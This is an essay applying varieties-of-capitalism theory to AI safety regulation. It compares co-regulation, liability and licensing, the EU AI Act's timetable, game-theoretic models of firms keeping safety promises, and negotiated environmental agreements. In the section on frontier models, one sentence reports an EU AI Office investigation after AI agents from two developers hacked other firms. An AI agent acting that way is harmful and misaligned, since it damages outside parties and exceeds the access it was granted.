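# Which AI safety rules suit coordinated and liberal market economies

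## Two types of market economy and the main ways to regulate AI safety

AI safety regulation consists of the public and private rules meant to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and the means of getting developers and users to follow them. A government's main options are to leave safety to firms, share the work with industry bodies and private testers, let injured people sue, or forbid an activity until an official has approved it. Which of these is easiest to adopt and run may depend on how a country already organises business, labour and finance. Political economists' best-known scheme for classifying these differences separates liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, from coordinated market economies, such as Germany.

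Suppose a law requires every maker of AI software for factory robots to test it against foreseeable failures before sale. In Germany, an industry association could do much of the work. Engineers from member firms would agree on a test procedure, the association would collect results and accident reports, and a firm that cut corners would risk its reputation with customers, suppliers and research partners. In the United States, the duty would more likely take effect through the courts. Each manufacturer would choose its own tests and keep records in case of a lawsuit, and after an injury a judge or jury would decide whether the testing had been good enough. This example exaggerates the contrast, since Germans also sue and American industries also have associations, but it shows how different people in each country can define, check and enforce the same legal duty.

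Institutional fit is the degree to which existing institutions make a regime easier to adopt, run and enforce. Good fit does not by itself show that a regime makes AI safer, because an association strong enough to organise a demanding test could also organise a lenient one. Few studies directly examine AI and economic type, so much of the argument has to rest on theory or on experience with older technologies such as chemicals, cars and medicines.

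### Liberal and coordinated market economies

The political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice set out the distinction between coordinated and liberal market economies in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). They start from the firm, which can make and sell things profitably only if it manages its relationships with workers, investors, suppliers and other companies. Each relationship poses a coordination problem, meaning that the best move for one side depends on what it expects the other to do. Their standard example is apprenticeships. A company that trains apprentices loses the money it spent if rivals hire them away, and a young worker who learns a narrow trade loses years of training if no job follows. Both hold back unless they have some assurance about what the other will do.

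In a liberal market economy, firms solve such problems mainly through competitive markets, formal contracts and internal hierarchy. Buyers and sellers deal at arm's length, watch prices, and owe each other what the contract states. Firms in a coordinated market economy also use markets and hierarchies, but they supplement them heavily with associations, networks, long-term ties and negotiation with labour. According to Hall and Soskice, these supplementary institutions must allow the parties to exchange information, monitor behaviour, punish those who defect from a joint effort, and deliberate until they reach agreement. A safety regulator needs much the same things, which is the reason for applying the theory to AI. However, Hall and Soskice developed it to explain corporate strategy, innovation and economic performance, so any application to AI safety is an inference from their work.

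They compare the two types of economy in five spheres, using Germany and the United States as their main examples. The descriptions below are theirs, so they date from around 2001.

Industrial relations means bargaining over wages and working conditions. German unions and employers' associations negotiate agreements for whole industries, usually following a lead settlement in engineering, and the associations bind their members to the result. Because pay for a given skill is then about equal across an industry, firms cannot easily lure away each other's workers. American employers mostly deal with each worker individually. Unions are weaker outside a few sectors, employers' associations are less cohesive, and wage restraint comes from competition and monetary and fiscal policy.

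In Germany the same associations and unions also supervise a publicly subsidised apprenticeship system. They negotiate the skill categories for each industry and press large firms to take their share of apprentices. American companies avoid long apprenticeships because competitors can hire away the workers they train. Schools and universities teach general skills instead, and firms add shorter courses in skills that workers can also use at other firms.

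The problem in corporate governance is how firms raise money and how investors make sure of a return. German companies had access to what Hall and Soskice call "patient capital", finance whose terms do not depend on the current year's profits. Investors can be patient only if they have another way to monitor the firm, and in Germany they got inside information through cross-shareholdings, suppliers, major customers and industry associations. The large banks had also been part of this network, but by 2001 they were already selling many of their industrial holdings. American investors are more dispersed and depend on published accounts, so managers attend to current earnings and the share price, and risk a hostile takeover if they neglect them. Young technology companies are a partial exception, which matters for AI. Venture capitalists have the expertise to monitor them directly, and take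 ownership stakes in return for the risk.

Relations between firms cover supply, joint research, technology transfer and technical standards. German industry associations promote common standards, and companies jointly finance a good deal of research. German courts support this cooperation by accepting unusually open-ended clauses in contracts between firms, provided the clauses rest on the prevailing standards of the relevant industry association. American courts tend to apply contracts as written, and antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, makes close collaboration risky. Until the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, American firms that collaborated closely could be sued for triple damages, and even afterwards only an estimated 1 to 7 per cent of private research spending went to collaborative projects. Knowledge instead moves between American firms when engineers change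 jobs or firms license technology. Standards often emerge from market competition, and the winning firm then licenses its technology to the others.

The last sphere is the firm's relationship with its own employees, who know things about its operations that managers do not and can withhold that knowledge. German employees elect works councils, which have considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions, and they have representatives on the supervisory boards that must approve major decisions. German chief executives can therefore rarely act alone, while American ones normally can, because top managers there have wide freedom to hire and fire and the law does not require them to set up any body that represents the staff.

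Two institutions are complementary if the presence of one raises the returns from the other. Hall and Soskice argue that a country with coordination in one sphere therefore tends to have it in others. As evidence that these combinations affect how firms behave, they cite a 1989 finding by the economist Michael Knetter. When a rising currency made exports more expensive, British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers, whereas German firms held their prices and accepted lower returns to keep market share. Hall and Soskice's explanation is that British firms had to protect profits to satisfy investors and could shed workers if sales fell, while German firms could more easily keep their financing when returns fell and had a workforce that was hard to lay off. This pricing evidence gives some reason to expect that firms in the two types of economy would also respond differently to a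 safety rule, but it does not show how.

### A spectrum with awkward cases

The two types are extremes, and actual countries lie between them. Among the larger rich economies, Hall and Soskice counted six as liberal (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten as coordinated (Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria). They considered France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey ambiguous, and suggested these might form a "Mediterranean" type. They did not rank the types, and thought both could perform satisfactorily in the long run. The list is about 25 years old, and researchers still dispute where some countries belong.

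Japanese companies coordinate mainly within *keiretsu*, families of companies from different sectors, rather than within industries. Nowadays a keiretsu often has one large manufacturer at its centre. Training, technology transfer and much standard-setting happen inside the family, while companies in the same industry compete hard and share little sensitive information. Government attempts to organise joint research within sectors had very limited success. An AI safety scheme in which rival developers pool incident reports through a sectoral association would therefore clearly suit Germany but much less clearly suit Japan, although both countries are called "coordinated".

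In France, the managers of leading companies often came through a few elite schools and the civil service, and kept closer ties to the state than to the rest of their own firms. They turn to the state for help more readily than British or German managers do. But the French state cannot fully replace missing business associations. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, whose work on vocational training Hall and Soskice draw on, found clear limits to what a government can achieve where no strong association monitors its members.

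Feldmann (2019), in *Global Varieties of Capitalism*, reports criticisms that the theory of two types of market economy has too few categories, focuses too much on firms and efficiency, and neglects the state. He also describes an alternative label for Japan, "networked market economy", which relies on trust and implicit long-term contracts instead of German-style bargaining. For a question about regulation, the neglect of the state is the most serious criticism, because two coordinated economies with equally strong associations may still differ in whether their governments can write a law, staff an agency and make credible threats to firms.

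### Four ways to regulate

The main regimes differ in who writes the rules, who checks that firms follow them, and whether the regime acts before or after harm occurs.

| Regime | Who writes the rule | Who checks | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Firms, without a legal mandate | The same firms | Before harm |
| Co-regulation | The state sets goals or a legal backstop; private bodies often write the detail | Firms or private testers, with a public authority behind them | Mostly before |
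| Liability | Legislatures and courts, usually in general terms | Injured parties, who sue, and courts | After |
| Licensing | A public authority, under a statute | The authority, which must approve first | Before |

Self-regulation was an early approach to governing AI. According to Smuha and Yeung in *The European Union's AI Act*, technology companies responded to public alarm in the late 2010s by issuing voluntary ethical codes of conduct and warning that legislation would stifle innovation. The European Commission at first accepted this approach and convened an expert group, about half of it from industry, to write non-binding guidelines.

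The European Union has since relied most on co-regulation. *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) applies the term to harmonised European technical standards and to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Firms that meet the standards are presumed to comply with the law, and the Code turns broad legal duties into concrete steps. Meyers expected model providers and national regulators to be the main drafters of the Code, and criticised the Commission for giving civil society groups a significant say. The Code still qualifies under a wider definition of co-regulation, in which "private bodies" include independent experts and campaigners.

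Liability is less established in EU AI policy. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive and then dropped it. Meyers regretted this because the directive could have clarified which firm along the chain from model to finished product is liable for what. The threat of damages also influences firms before any harm occurs, if they expect to be sued and have the money to lose.

Licensing in the strict sense, where an act is unlawful until a public authority approves it, is rare in AI law. The EU's rules on police use of live facial recognition in public places come close. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes a ban with limited exceptions. Where an exception applies, Article 5 of the Act requires a court or an independent authority to authorise each use in advance, unless the case is urgent.

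Rules that apply before harm occurs do not always amount to licensing. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems will have to meet strict requirements before they reach the market, but in many cases the provider will assess its own system. Smuha and Yeung object that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to AI providers "without adequate oversight". How well self-assessment suits a country also depends a good deal on who else is watching the providers, such as a works council, an association, an insurer or a plaintiff's lawyer, and countries differ in which of these they have.

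### Frontier models and everyday AI

Two kinds of AI risk call for separate treatment. One is severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few developers make, mostly in the United States and China. In October 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees such models, was investigating the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. The article relied on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers the conduct.

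The other is harm from AI in products and workplaces, which can arise in any country. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams, assists a surgical robot, decides on loans or keeps critical infrastructure safe. Many firms are involved, often small ones, and most buy their AI from someone else.

Confusing everyday harms from AI with the risks of frontier AI would spoil the comparison of economies. Germany has many firms that build AI into machinery or use it to manage staff, so its associations and works councils have plenty of work to do on everyday harms, but it has few if any frontier developers for them to coordinate. Nearly all the leading frontier developers outside China are in one liberal market economy, the United States, and China is not among the rich democracies for which Hall and Soskice devised their types. Researchers can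 therefore compare, at least in principle, how a dozen coordinated economies and half a dozen liberal ones handle everyday AI, but not how they handle their own frontier developers.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the two kinds of risk separately. It sorts AI systems by use into four levels. According to the European Commission, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work; sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk assessment, good data, activity logs, documentation and human oversight; requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; and leaves the rest, such as spam filters, alone. General-purpose models have their own rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines them as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of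 all such models have transparency and copyright duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the 2024 text, as reprinted by the consultancy DATUREX, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the risks; the Commission can demand access to a model, fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

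A set of amendments called the digital omnibus changed the EU AI Act's timetable in July 2026. Most of the dates below appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) adds the deadline for older general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
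| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys |

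Before the omnibus, every rule was to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up authorities and conformity assessment. As of December 2026, therefore, nobody can observe how the high-risk regime works in Germany, Ireland or anywhere else, and predictions about it rest on theory and on other product laws. Enforcement against model providers, however, has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office still prefers what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

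## Why a safety regime might depend on economic institutions

The clearest reason to expect a safety regime to suit some economies better than others comes from a short passage on economic policy in Hall and Soskice's introduction. Their argument concerns who can get information from firms and whom firms will trust with it. They had training, technology and regional development in mind and did not discuss AI, so the argument may fail for AI safety wherever preventing harm differs from training apprentices. Little later work applies the argument to AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the political science literature on AI from the standpoint of comparative political economy, found that important questions remained unstudied. According to *In Search of Institutional Complementarities* (2021), very few scholars use research on types of capitalism to propose policy reforms of any kind.

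### The argument about information

Hall and Soskice think the main problem in economic policy is getting firms to cooperate with each other. Political economists since the 1960s had often focused instead on the state's dealings with individual firms, in which officials decided what firms should do and then devised regulations or payments to make them do it. Markets can sometimes achieve this cooperation between firms, and the government's task is then to make those markets work better. In wage bargaining or joint research, however, a firm does well only if other firms do their part, and officials usually know too little to tell each firm what its part should be.

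This leads them to separate two kinds of policy. A "market-incentive" policy changes what firms stand to gain or lose and leaves each to respond as it likes. Tax breaks for investing in a poor region are an example. A "coordination-oriented" policy tries to improve firms' skills or technology by addressing their needs fairly precisely, so whoever runs it must know a lot about them. The argument that coordination-oriented policies suit coordinated economies can be set out in five steps:

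1. The policy works only if whoever runs it has detailed private information from firms.
2. Firms hesitate to give this information to a government, which might later use it against them.
3. A strong business association can collect the information instead, and can monitor its members and mildly punish those who do not do their part.
4. Firms will take part only if they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain.
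5. Coordinated economies usually have such associations and liberal economies usually do not, so coordination-oriented policies are more feasible in coordinated economies, and liberal economies do better with market-incentive policies.

The first premise, that regulators need private information from firms, is plausible for rules that must be tailored to a product, but not for plain prohibitions. A regulator writing a rule on how AI-guided factory robots should behave near people would want to know how often the robots have nearly hit someone, which only the manufacturers and their customers know. A safety regulator, unlike a training ministry, can often compel firms to disclose information, as the EU's AI Office can with model developers. But an official who has never heard of a near miss will not know to ask for the record of it. Plain prohibitions, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition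 at work, need very little information from firms.

Hall and Soskice draw on the political scientist Stewart Wood for the idea that firms fear the state. Governments are powerful and respond to unpredictable pressures, so a ministry that promised confidentiality this year may break the promise after an election or a scandal. That would be a betrayal in training policy, but in safety policy it is harder to say what the government ought to promise, because part of a regulator's job is to act against a firm that reports a dangerous product. A workable bargain would have to be narrower. For example, the regulator might agree not to punish firms for near misses that they report promptly, while keeping its powers over defects that they conceal. Firms also have reason to fear each other. Hall and Soskice list the sharing of proprietary information as a central problem between firms, and an AI developer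 whose main asset is its training methods might well prefer to show them to an official rather than to a committee of competitors.

Firms have reason to trust an association because it is independent of the government and answers to its members. Its officials know the industry well enough to notice a false report, and a firm that misleads them risks its reputation in a network it will need for years. In Germany, most firms in a sector belong to its association and get many other benefits from membership, so the association can put pressure on them without legal powers. In return for running the policy, the association gets resources and authority from the state. Hall and Soskice call this an "implicit contract" and stress that governments can encourage associations of this kind but cannot create them.

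The most serious objection to applying the theory to AI is that an industry association has less reason to prevent harm to outsiders than harm to its members. When firms poach each other's apprentices, the victims are other firms, so an association that restrains poachers serves its own members. When a robot injures a worker, or hiring software rejects qualified applicants, most of the loss falls on people outside the association. Hall and Soskice define more effective coordination as an outcome that makes some participants better off and none worse off, so an agreement among manufacturers to test lightly could count as an improvement. The objection is weaker if one firm's accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry, if unions have a say in the association's decisions, or if the government is credibly threatening a stricter law, because the association then has its own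 reasons to police its members. The theory explains how firms could organise a safety scheme, but without any such pressure it does not explain why they would make it a good one.

### Can firms trust the government's promise?

Wood adds that the organisation of politics matters as well as that of the economy. A government's promise to industry is more credible if industry can punish the government for breaking it. Hall and Soskice mention three sources of such power. Business and labour groups may have authority inside political parties. They may help run so many areas of policy that they can respond to a broken promise in one by withdrawing cooperation in another. Or policy-making may be so decentralised that they can block a decision at many points.

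Contrary to the usual view of what makes a state effective, a government's power can make it harder to win cooperation from firms. Successive British governments adopted schemes to reorganise industry, and the schemes failed. Wood argued that they failed because the Westminster system concentrates so much power in the executive that business and labour groups were reluctant to trust it, whereas many observers blamed the government's lack of levers over firms. French governments had similar difficulty with regional and technological schemes that required firms to work together, partly because France lacked strong associations and partly because power was concentrated in Paris. These cases are evidence about industrial policy, but they suggest that a government can easily announce a cooperative AI safety scheme and then find that firms withhold the information it needs.

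The United States fits neither the British nor the German pattern. Most liberal economies have Westminster governments, but the American system divides power among the president, Congress, the courts and the states. American firms therefore have many ways to resist a government that breaks its promises. But on this theory they lack an association broad enough to make the bargain and hold its members to it.

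Yet an industry that can punish the government for breaking a promise can also punish it for tightening a rule. A vocational training arrangement may do little damage if it stays the same for twenty years, but AI developers release markedly more capable models within months, and a regulator may learn something that makes last year's agreement seem reckless. Perhaps the government could commit to a procedure instead of a standard, promising to consult the association and publish its evidence before changing a rule. It is unclear whether firms would share sensitive information in return for so modest a promise.

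### Complementary institutions

The argument also relies on institutional complementarity, which can be put in symbols. Let V be the total return from a pair of institutions A and B. They are complementary if

V(both) − V(A alone) > V(B alone) − V(neither).

Two institutions are complements when the presence of one raises the returns from the other. A stock market, for instance, may yield higher returns if regulations make companies publish fuller accounts. Institutions are substitutes when the absence of one raises the returns from the other. In AI safety, a general legal duty to test products probably does more good where an association can turn it into a detailed procedure, which would make the two complements. Lawsuits may add less where an association already catches careless firms, which would make lawsuits and associations partial substitutes.

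Hall and Soskice suggest two ways complementarity could lead countries to develop institutions that fit together. Networks built for one purpose can serve another. For example, associations that run apprenticeships may begin to set technical standards too. Firms may also press governments for institutions that complement existing ones. As evidence, Hall and Soskice plot rich countries by stock market size and strength of employment protection. Liberal economies tend to have larger stock markets and weaker protection, while coordinated economies tend to have smaller markets and stronger protection. Complementarity would produce this pattern, but so could a shared history. Hall and Soskice acknowledge that many liberal economies were British colonies. They also allow that different institutions can sometimes do the same job.

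Hall and Soskice advise governments to choose policies that complement the ways of coordinating their country already has. They expected a British government to raise skills more by expanding formal education than by copying German apprenticeships, and they warned that competition policies that serve Britain well might damage cooperation among German firms. Feldmann summarises the theory as saying that economies with complementary institutions tend to do better than hybrids with an incoherent mixture. If that is right, a British copy of a German safety body would achieve less than the original, even with the same powers and budget. The theory should be applied to safety with caution, however, because it defines complementarity by total returns, regardless of who receives them, and safety rules are often meant to protect people who get none of the profits.

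### When firms keep a safety promise

A simple repeated game, purely illustrative in both its structure and its numbers, makes the role of associations more exact. Suppose several rival firms promise each other to run an expensive safety test before every release. Each firm earns C per period while all of them keep the promise. A firm that secretly skips the test saves time and money and earns T, which is more than C. In each period it cheats, the others catch it with probability p. If they do, cooperation ends and the firm earns P, which is less than C, in every later period. The firm gives the next period a weight d, between 0 and 1, so at d = 0.8 a pound next period counts as 80 pence now.

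Keeping the promise for ever is worth

C + dC + d²C + … = C/(1 − d).

Let V be the value of cheating until caught. The firm receives T now. In the next period it has either been caught, which leaves it with P for ever, or escaped, which puts it back where it started:

V = T + d[p·P/(1 − d) + (1 − p)·V].

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − d)·T + d·p·P] / [(1 − d)(1 − d + d·p)].

The firm keeps its promise if C/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into

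d·p·(C − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − C).

The left side grows with the chance of being caught and the loss that follows, while the right side grows with the temptation to cheat. With C = 10, P = 4 and d = 0.8, the condition becomes 4.8p ≥ 0.2(T − 10), which gives the following results.

| Earnings while cheating (T) | Chance of detection needed per period (p) |
|---|---|
| 14 | at least 1/6 |
| 30 | at least 5/6 |
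| 40 | no level is enough, since p would have to be 1.25 |

The promise becomes impossible to sustain once T exceeds 34, even if every act of cheating comes to light at once.

An association can raise p by collecting incident reports and bringing together engineers who would notice if a competitor had skipped a test. It can lower P by excluding a firm that cheats from joint research or other benefits. Patient investors and long-term ties between firms may raise d, because a firm that expects to deal with the same partners for decades has more to lose. Milder punishment requires a higher detection rate. If being caught reduces earnings only from 10 to 8, even the small temptation of T = 14 requires a detection rate of one half, three times the rate needed when earnings fall to 4.

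Detection and punishment are also complementary in the sense defined above, because the formula multiplies them. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the left side by 0.64 if the loss from being caught is 2 per period, and by 1.92 if it is 6. An association's ability to detect violations is therefore more valuable where the firms it catches face severe penalties. The law can provide those penalties. If a court or regulator imposes a fine of 45, payable in the period after the firm is caught, a detection rate of one half is just sufficient at T = 40, where association penalties alone could never work. This is a reason to prefer co-regulation, in which a public authority backs the private body, to self-regulation by the industry alone.

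A race between AI developers makes every part of the condition harder to meet. T is large if the first company to release a new model captures most of the market. d is small if managers believe that the next few months will decide which companies survive. With T back at 14 but d reduced to 0.5, the required detection rate rises from 1/6 to 2/3, and once d falls below 0.4 no amount of monitoring is enough. The winner may also escape punishment. If its lead lets it earn at least C without anyone's cooperation, the left side is zero or negative and the promise fails. An association that keeps robot manufacturers honest could therefore fail among frontier developers, and it would fail in Germany for the same reasons as in the United States.

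Satisfying the condition does not guarantee cooperation either. Repeated games of this sort have many stable outcomes, including one in which every firm cheats because it expects the others to. Hall and Soskice argue that shared expectations built through experience often determine which outcome firms reach, and that formal institutions rarely do. A young industry has had little time to build such expectations. Firms may also disagree about what to promise. Two developers might both prefer a common test to none, while each wants the test that its own product passes cheaply. Hall and Soskice say that regular discussion inside an association can help settle such disputes and help firms agree on how to respond to unfamiliar problems. But because the game's payoffs include only the firms' earnings, firms could keep a promise to run a useless test as faithfully as a promise to run a good one.

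### The theory's record on innovation

The theory's best-known prediction concerns innovation, and checking it is one way to judge how far to trust the theory. Hall and Soskice expected liberal economies to be better at radical innovation (entirely new products or major changes in production) and coordinated economies to be better at incremental innovation (steady small improvements). An American company that wants to enter a new field can hire specialists, dismiss them if the project fails, or buy a firm that already has the technology. A German company has skilled employees who are secure enough in their jobs to suggest improvements, and suppliers and customers who work closely enough with it to do the same.

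They supported this with European Patent Office data on 30 classes of technology in 1983–84 and 1993–94. For each class, they took its share of a country's patents and subtracted its share of the world's patents. If machine tools made up 6 per cent of German patents and 4 per cent of all patents, for example, Germany would count as specialised in machine tools. German firms specialised in fields such as mechanical engineering, transport and machine tools, where progress is mostly incremental. American firms specialised in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications, where it is more often radical. The two countries' specialisations were almost opposite, and the pattern held in both periods. However, they compared only two countries, and they classified whole fields as radical or incremental instead of measuring how novel each invention was.

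*Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2004) tested the claim on all the countries in the theory over several decades. Taylor counted patents and scholarly publications, weighting each by how often it was later cited. Little of this evidence showed the predicted pattern. Earlier support for the claim depended heavily on including the United States, a major outlier, among the liberal economies.

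Later work was slightly more favourable to the claim that liberal market economies innovate more radically. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, agreed that the original test was fundamentally flawed, and extended Taylor's analysis with more measures of radicalness and comparisons within industries. They found that the claim failed as a general rule but held for a substantial number of industries and for one important dimension of radicalness. Their 2007 working paper of the same title had concluded that the hypothesis did not hold. *Comparative institutional advantage* (2018), a history of the wider idea that institutions give countries distinct economic strengths, is subtitled "an obituary". Blyth and Schwartz, in *In search of varieties of capitalism*, ask whether the types exist in the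 world or only in the analysis, and argue that some classifications are more real and useful than others.

The argument about regulation could still be right, because it doesn't depend on patents, only on some countries having associations that firms trust and others lacking them. But the innovation record shows the risk of inferring outcomes directly from a country's label, so it is better to ask whether the country has the particular institution that a regime needs. A pattern that disappears when the United States is left out is weak evidence for the theory. Taylor's finding about the United States therefore matters even more for AI than it did for patents, because so many frontier developers are there that comparing liberal with coordinated economies can easily become comparing the United States with everyone else.

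### Predictions for AI safety regimes

Anyone making a prediction has to specify whether it is about feasibility, adoption or effectiveness. A regime is feasible if a country's institutions can run and enforce it at a reasonable cost. It is adopted if a government enacts it, and effective if it reduces harm. A regime can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The British industrial schemes were adopted but proved infeasible. The EU adopted its high-risk rules for AI and then had to postpone them.

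The theory is most relevant to feasibility, somewhat relevant to adoption, and hardly relevant to effectiveness. It bears on adoption because Hall and Soskice expect governments to support new international rules only if the rules do not threaten the institutions that give their firms an advantage. They cite the political scientist Orfeo Fioretos, who traced Britain's opt-out from the EU's social charter to a wish to protect its liberal market economy.

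| Regime | What it needs | Where it should be more feasible | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-regulation | Associations that firms trust, and a government whose promises they believe | Coordinated economies | Liberal economies run demanding industry-written rules just as well |
| Liability | Firms that respond individually to the expected cost of harm, and courts that can impose it | Liberal economies | Firms in coordinated economies face and respond to lawsuits just as strongly |
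| Licensing | A public authority able to judge applications and refuse them | No clear prediction | Neither pattern would contradict the theory |

The prediction for co-regulation follows most directly. It should hold most strongly for negotiated agreements, in which an industry association accepts a target and the regulator holds back in return, provided that competition law lets the firms cooperate. It should also hold more strongly in Germany than in Japan, where firms coordinate within keiretsu (business groups).

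Liability resembles Hall and Soskice's examples of market-incentive policy, although they do not list it themselves. The prospect of paying damages puts a price on harm and leaves each firm to choose its own precautions. Nobody has to organise the industry or persuade firms to share information in advance, and after an accident the victim's lawyers have a reason to look for that information.

The theory does not clearly favour either type of economy for licensing. The regulator itself must judge firms' private information, which Hall and Soskice think states do badly. A coordinated economy's associations might help by preparing common tests. But a licence needs no bargain between firms, and the regulator can refuse one to a company that withholds information. A strong central executive, which was a handicap for the British industrial schemes, could be an advantage here. In either type of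 economy, the state's competence probably matters most.

The repeated game implies that differences between coordinated and liberal market economies should be easiest to see in everyday AI, where many firms deal with each other for years and the gain from skipping a test is modest. Frontier developers in a close race may be too tempted to skip tests for even a strong industry association to restrain them. Any regime that works there will probably need heavy legal penalties or the power to stop a release.

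## Industry associations and negotiated safety commitments

Around 2000 the European Union had more than 300 voluntary environmental agreements between government and industry, many of them negotiated, while the United States had concluded only about 42 since 1988 (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001, *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*). This gap is what one would expect if cooperative regulation needs the kind of associations that coordinated economies have. Governments have long experience of negotiating such agreements over pollution but hardly any over AI, so most of the evidence below comes from chemicals, energy and nuclear power. That evidence supports the theory less clearly than the totals suggest, because some European agreements required very little of firms, and two American industries that set up their own safety programmes after disasters had opposite results.

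### How an agreement works

An agreement starts with a bargain over a target. For example, a government wants lower emissions and is considering a law or tax if it does not get them. The industry association offers something that will cost its members less. In the talks that led to Germany's 1995 climate pledge, industry negotiated the government's proposed cut in carbon dioxide emissions down from 25 per cent to 20.

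The association then has to divide the target among its members. The German pledge gave each participating association a target but set none for individual companies. The Dutch went further. Their first National Environmental Policy Plan, in 1989, set long-term national goals, which officials broke down by sector. In 1993 the chemical industry accepted 61 numerical targets for 2000 and 2010, and each participating company had to write a plan every four years listing what it would do to meet them.

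Someone must also check the results. In the Netherlands, environmental groups did a growing share of the monitoring. In Germany, an economic research institute, RWI, reported on progress, but it used figures from the industry associations.

Finally, firms need a reason to keep their commitments. Most German agreements had no legal force, so the government relied on the threat of regulating the whole industry, including the companies that had met their commitments. Dutch agreements were private-law contracts, which the authorities could enforce in the civil courts, and companies with acceptable plans got easier treatment when they applied for permits.

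A machine builders' association could make a similar promise about AI, for example to halve the number of serious incidents with AI-guided robots in five years. This would be harder to verify than the chemical industry's promise, because outsiders can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel use, but incidents count only if somebody reports them. The easiest way to meet the target would be to report fewer incidents.

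### Four countries compared

Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, asked why countries use negotiated agreements so differently. They compared the institutions of the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and rated how favourable each country was to them.

| Country | Agreements around 2000 | Usual form | Rated potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 40 voluntary agreements; Project XL the only major negotiated one | Flexibility for individual firms | Low |
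| Germany | About 90 voluntary agreements, mostly negotiated | Industry-wide, non-binding, in place of regulation | Medium |
| Netherlands | Over 100 negotiated agreements | Binding contracts by sector, linked to permits | High |
| France | About 20 negotiated agreements | Trial runs for later laws | High |

Their explanation is that firms will not spend money on a voluntary target unless they believe the regulator can keep its side of the bargain, and that American regulators often cannot. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares responsibility with several federal departments, answers to several committees in each house of Congress, and works alongside state regulators that have their own laws. Most environmental statutes also let any citizen sue the agency for exceeding its authority or neglecting its duties.

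Project XL, which began in 1995, had all of these problems. A company agreed to a stricter standard for its site than the law required, and in return could choose how to meet it. The chip maker Intel accepted one cap on air emissions for a whole facility in place of separate limits for each source. It could then change its production processes without a new permit, and avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year. But Congress had never given the EPA clear authority to relax the rules, so firms could not be sure that their deals would survive a lawsuit. The agency brought outside groups into the talks to prevent such suits, which sometimes prolonged the talks until they cost firms more than the flexibility was worth.

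American industry was also poorly placed to bargain as a group. Its trade associations mainly lobby and provide services, and antitrust law discourages them from doing much more. In 1994 the EPA tried to negotiate an industry-wide limit on solvent emissions from paints and coatings, but failed because the manufacturers differed too much to agree on a common target. The EPA did sign an agreement with the American Forest & Paper Association that year on spreading paper-mill sludge on land, after it had proposed regulating the practice.

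The explanation fits the American case well but the European cases less well. France gets a higher rating than Germany, mainly because its government is more centralised and offers outsiders fewer ways in, yet it had less than a quarter as many agreements. Germany has much stronger business associations than France, so the totals fit Hall and Soskice's emphasis on associations better than an emphasis on central power. Delmas and Terlaak also say Germany's governing coalition controls both houses of parliament, but opposition parties have often held the upper house, as they did in the mid-1990s. Because the United States is the only liberal market economy of the four, the comparison cannot separate the effects of a liberal market economy from those of American government.

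### Whose power makes a promise credible?

As discussed earlier, Wood argued that business trusts a government it can punish. Delmas and Terlaak come close to the opposite view. They think regulators need discretion, and that dispersed power and easy access for outsiders make regulators' promises less credible. They acknowledge that most earlier research tied credible regulation to limits on the government.

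Much of the conflict disappears if one separates the promise in an agreement from the threat. Suppose a law would cost an industry L and an agreement would cost it A. Let r be the chance that the government imposes the law if the industry refuses to bargain, and q the chance that the law arrives anyway after the industry has complied. Refusing then costs rL on average, and complying costs A + qL. The industry will accept the agreement only if

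A ≤ (r − q)L.

The gap between r and q therefore limits how much a government can ask for. The limits below assume that the law would cost 100 and use invented but plausible values for r and q.

| Type of government | r | q | Most the industry would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, with courts open to outsiders | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Powerful and unconstrained | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Able to legislate, but dependent on producer groups | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 |

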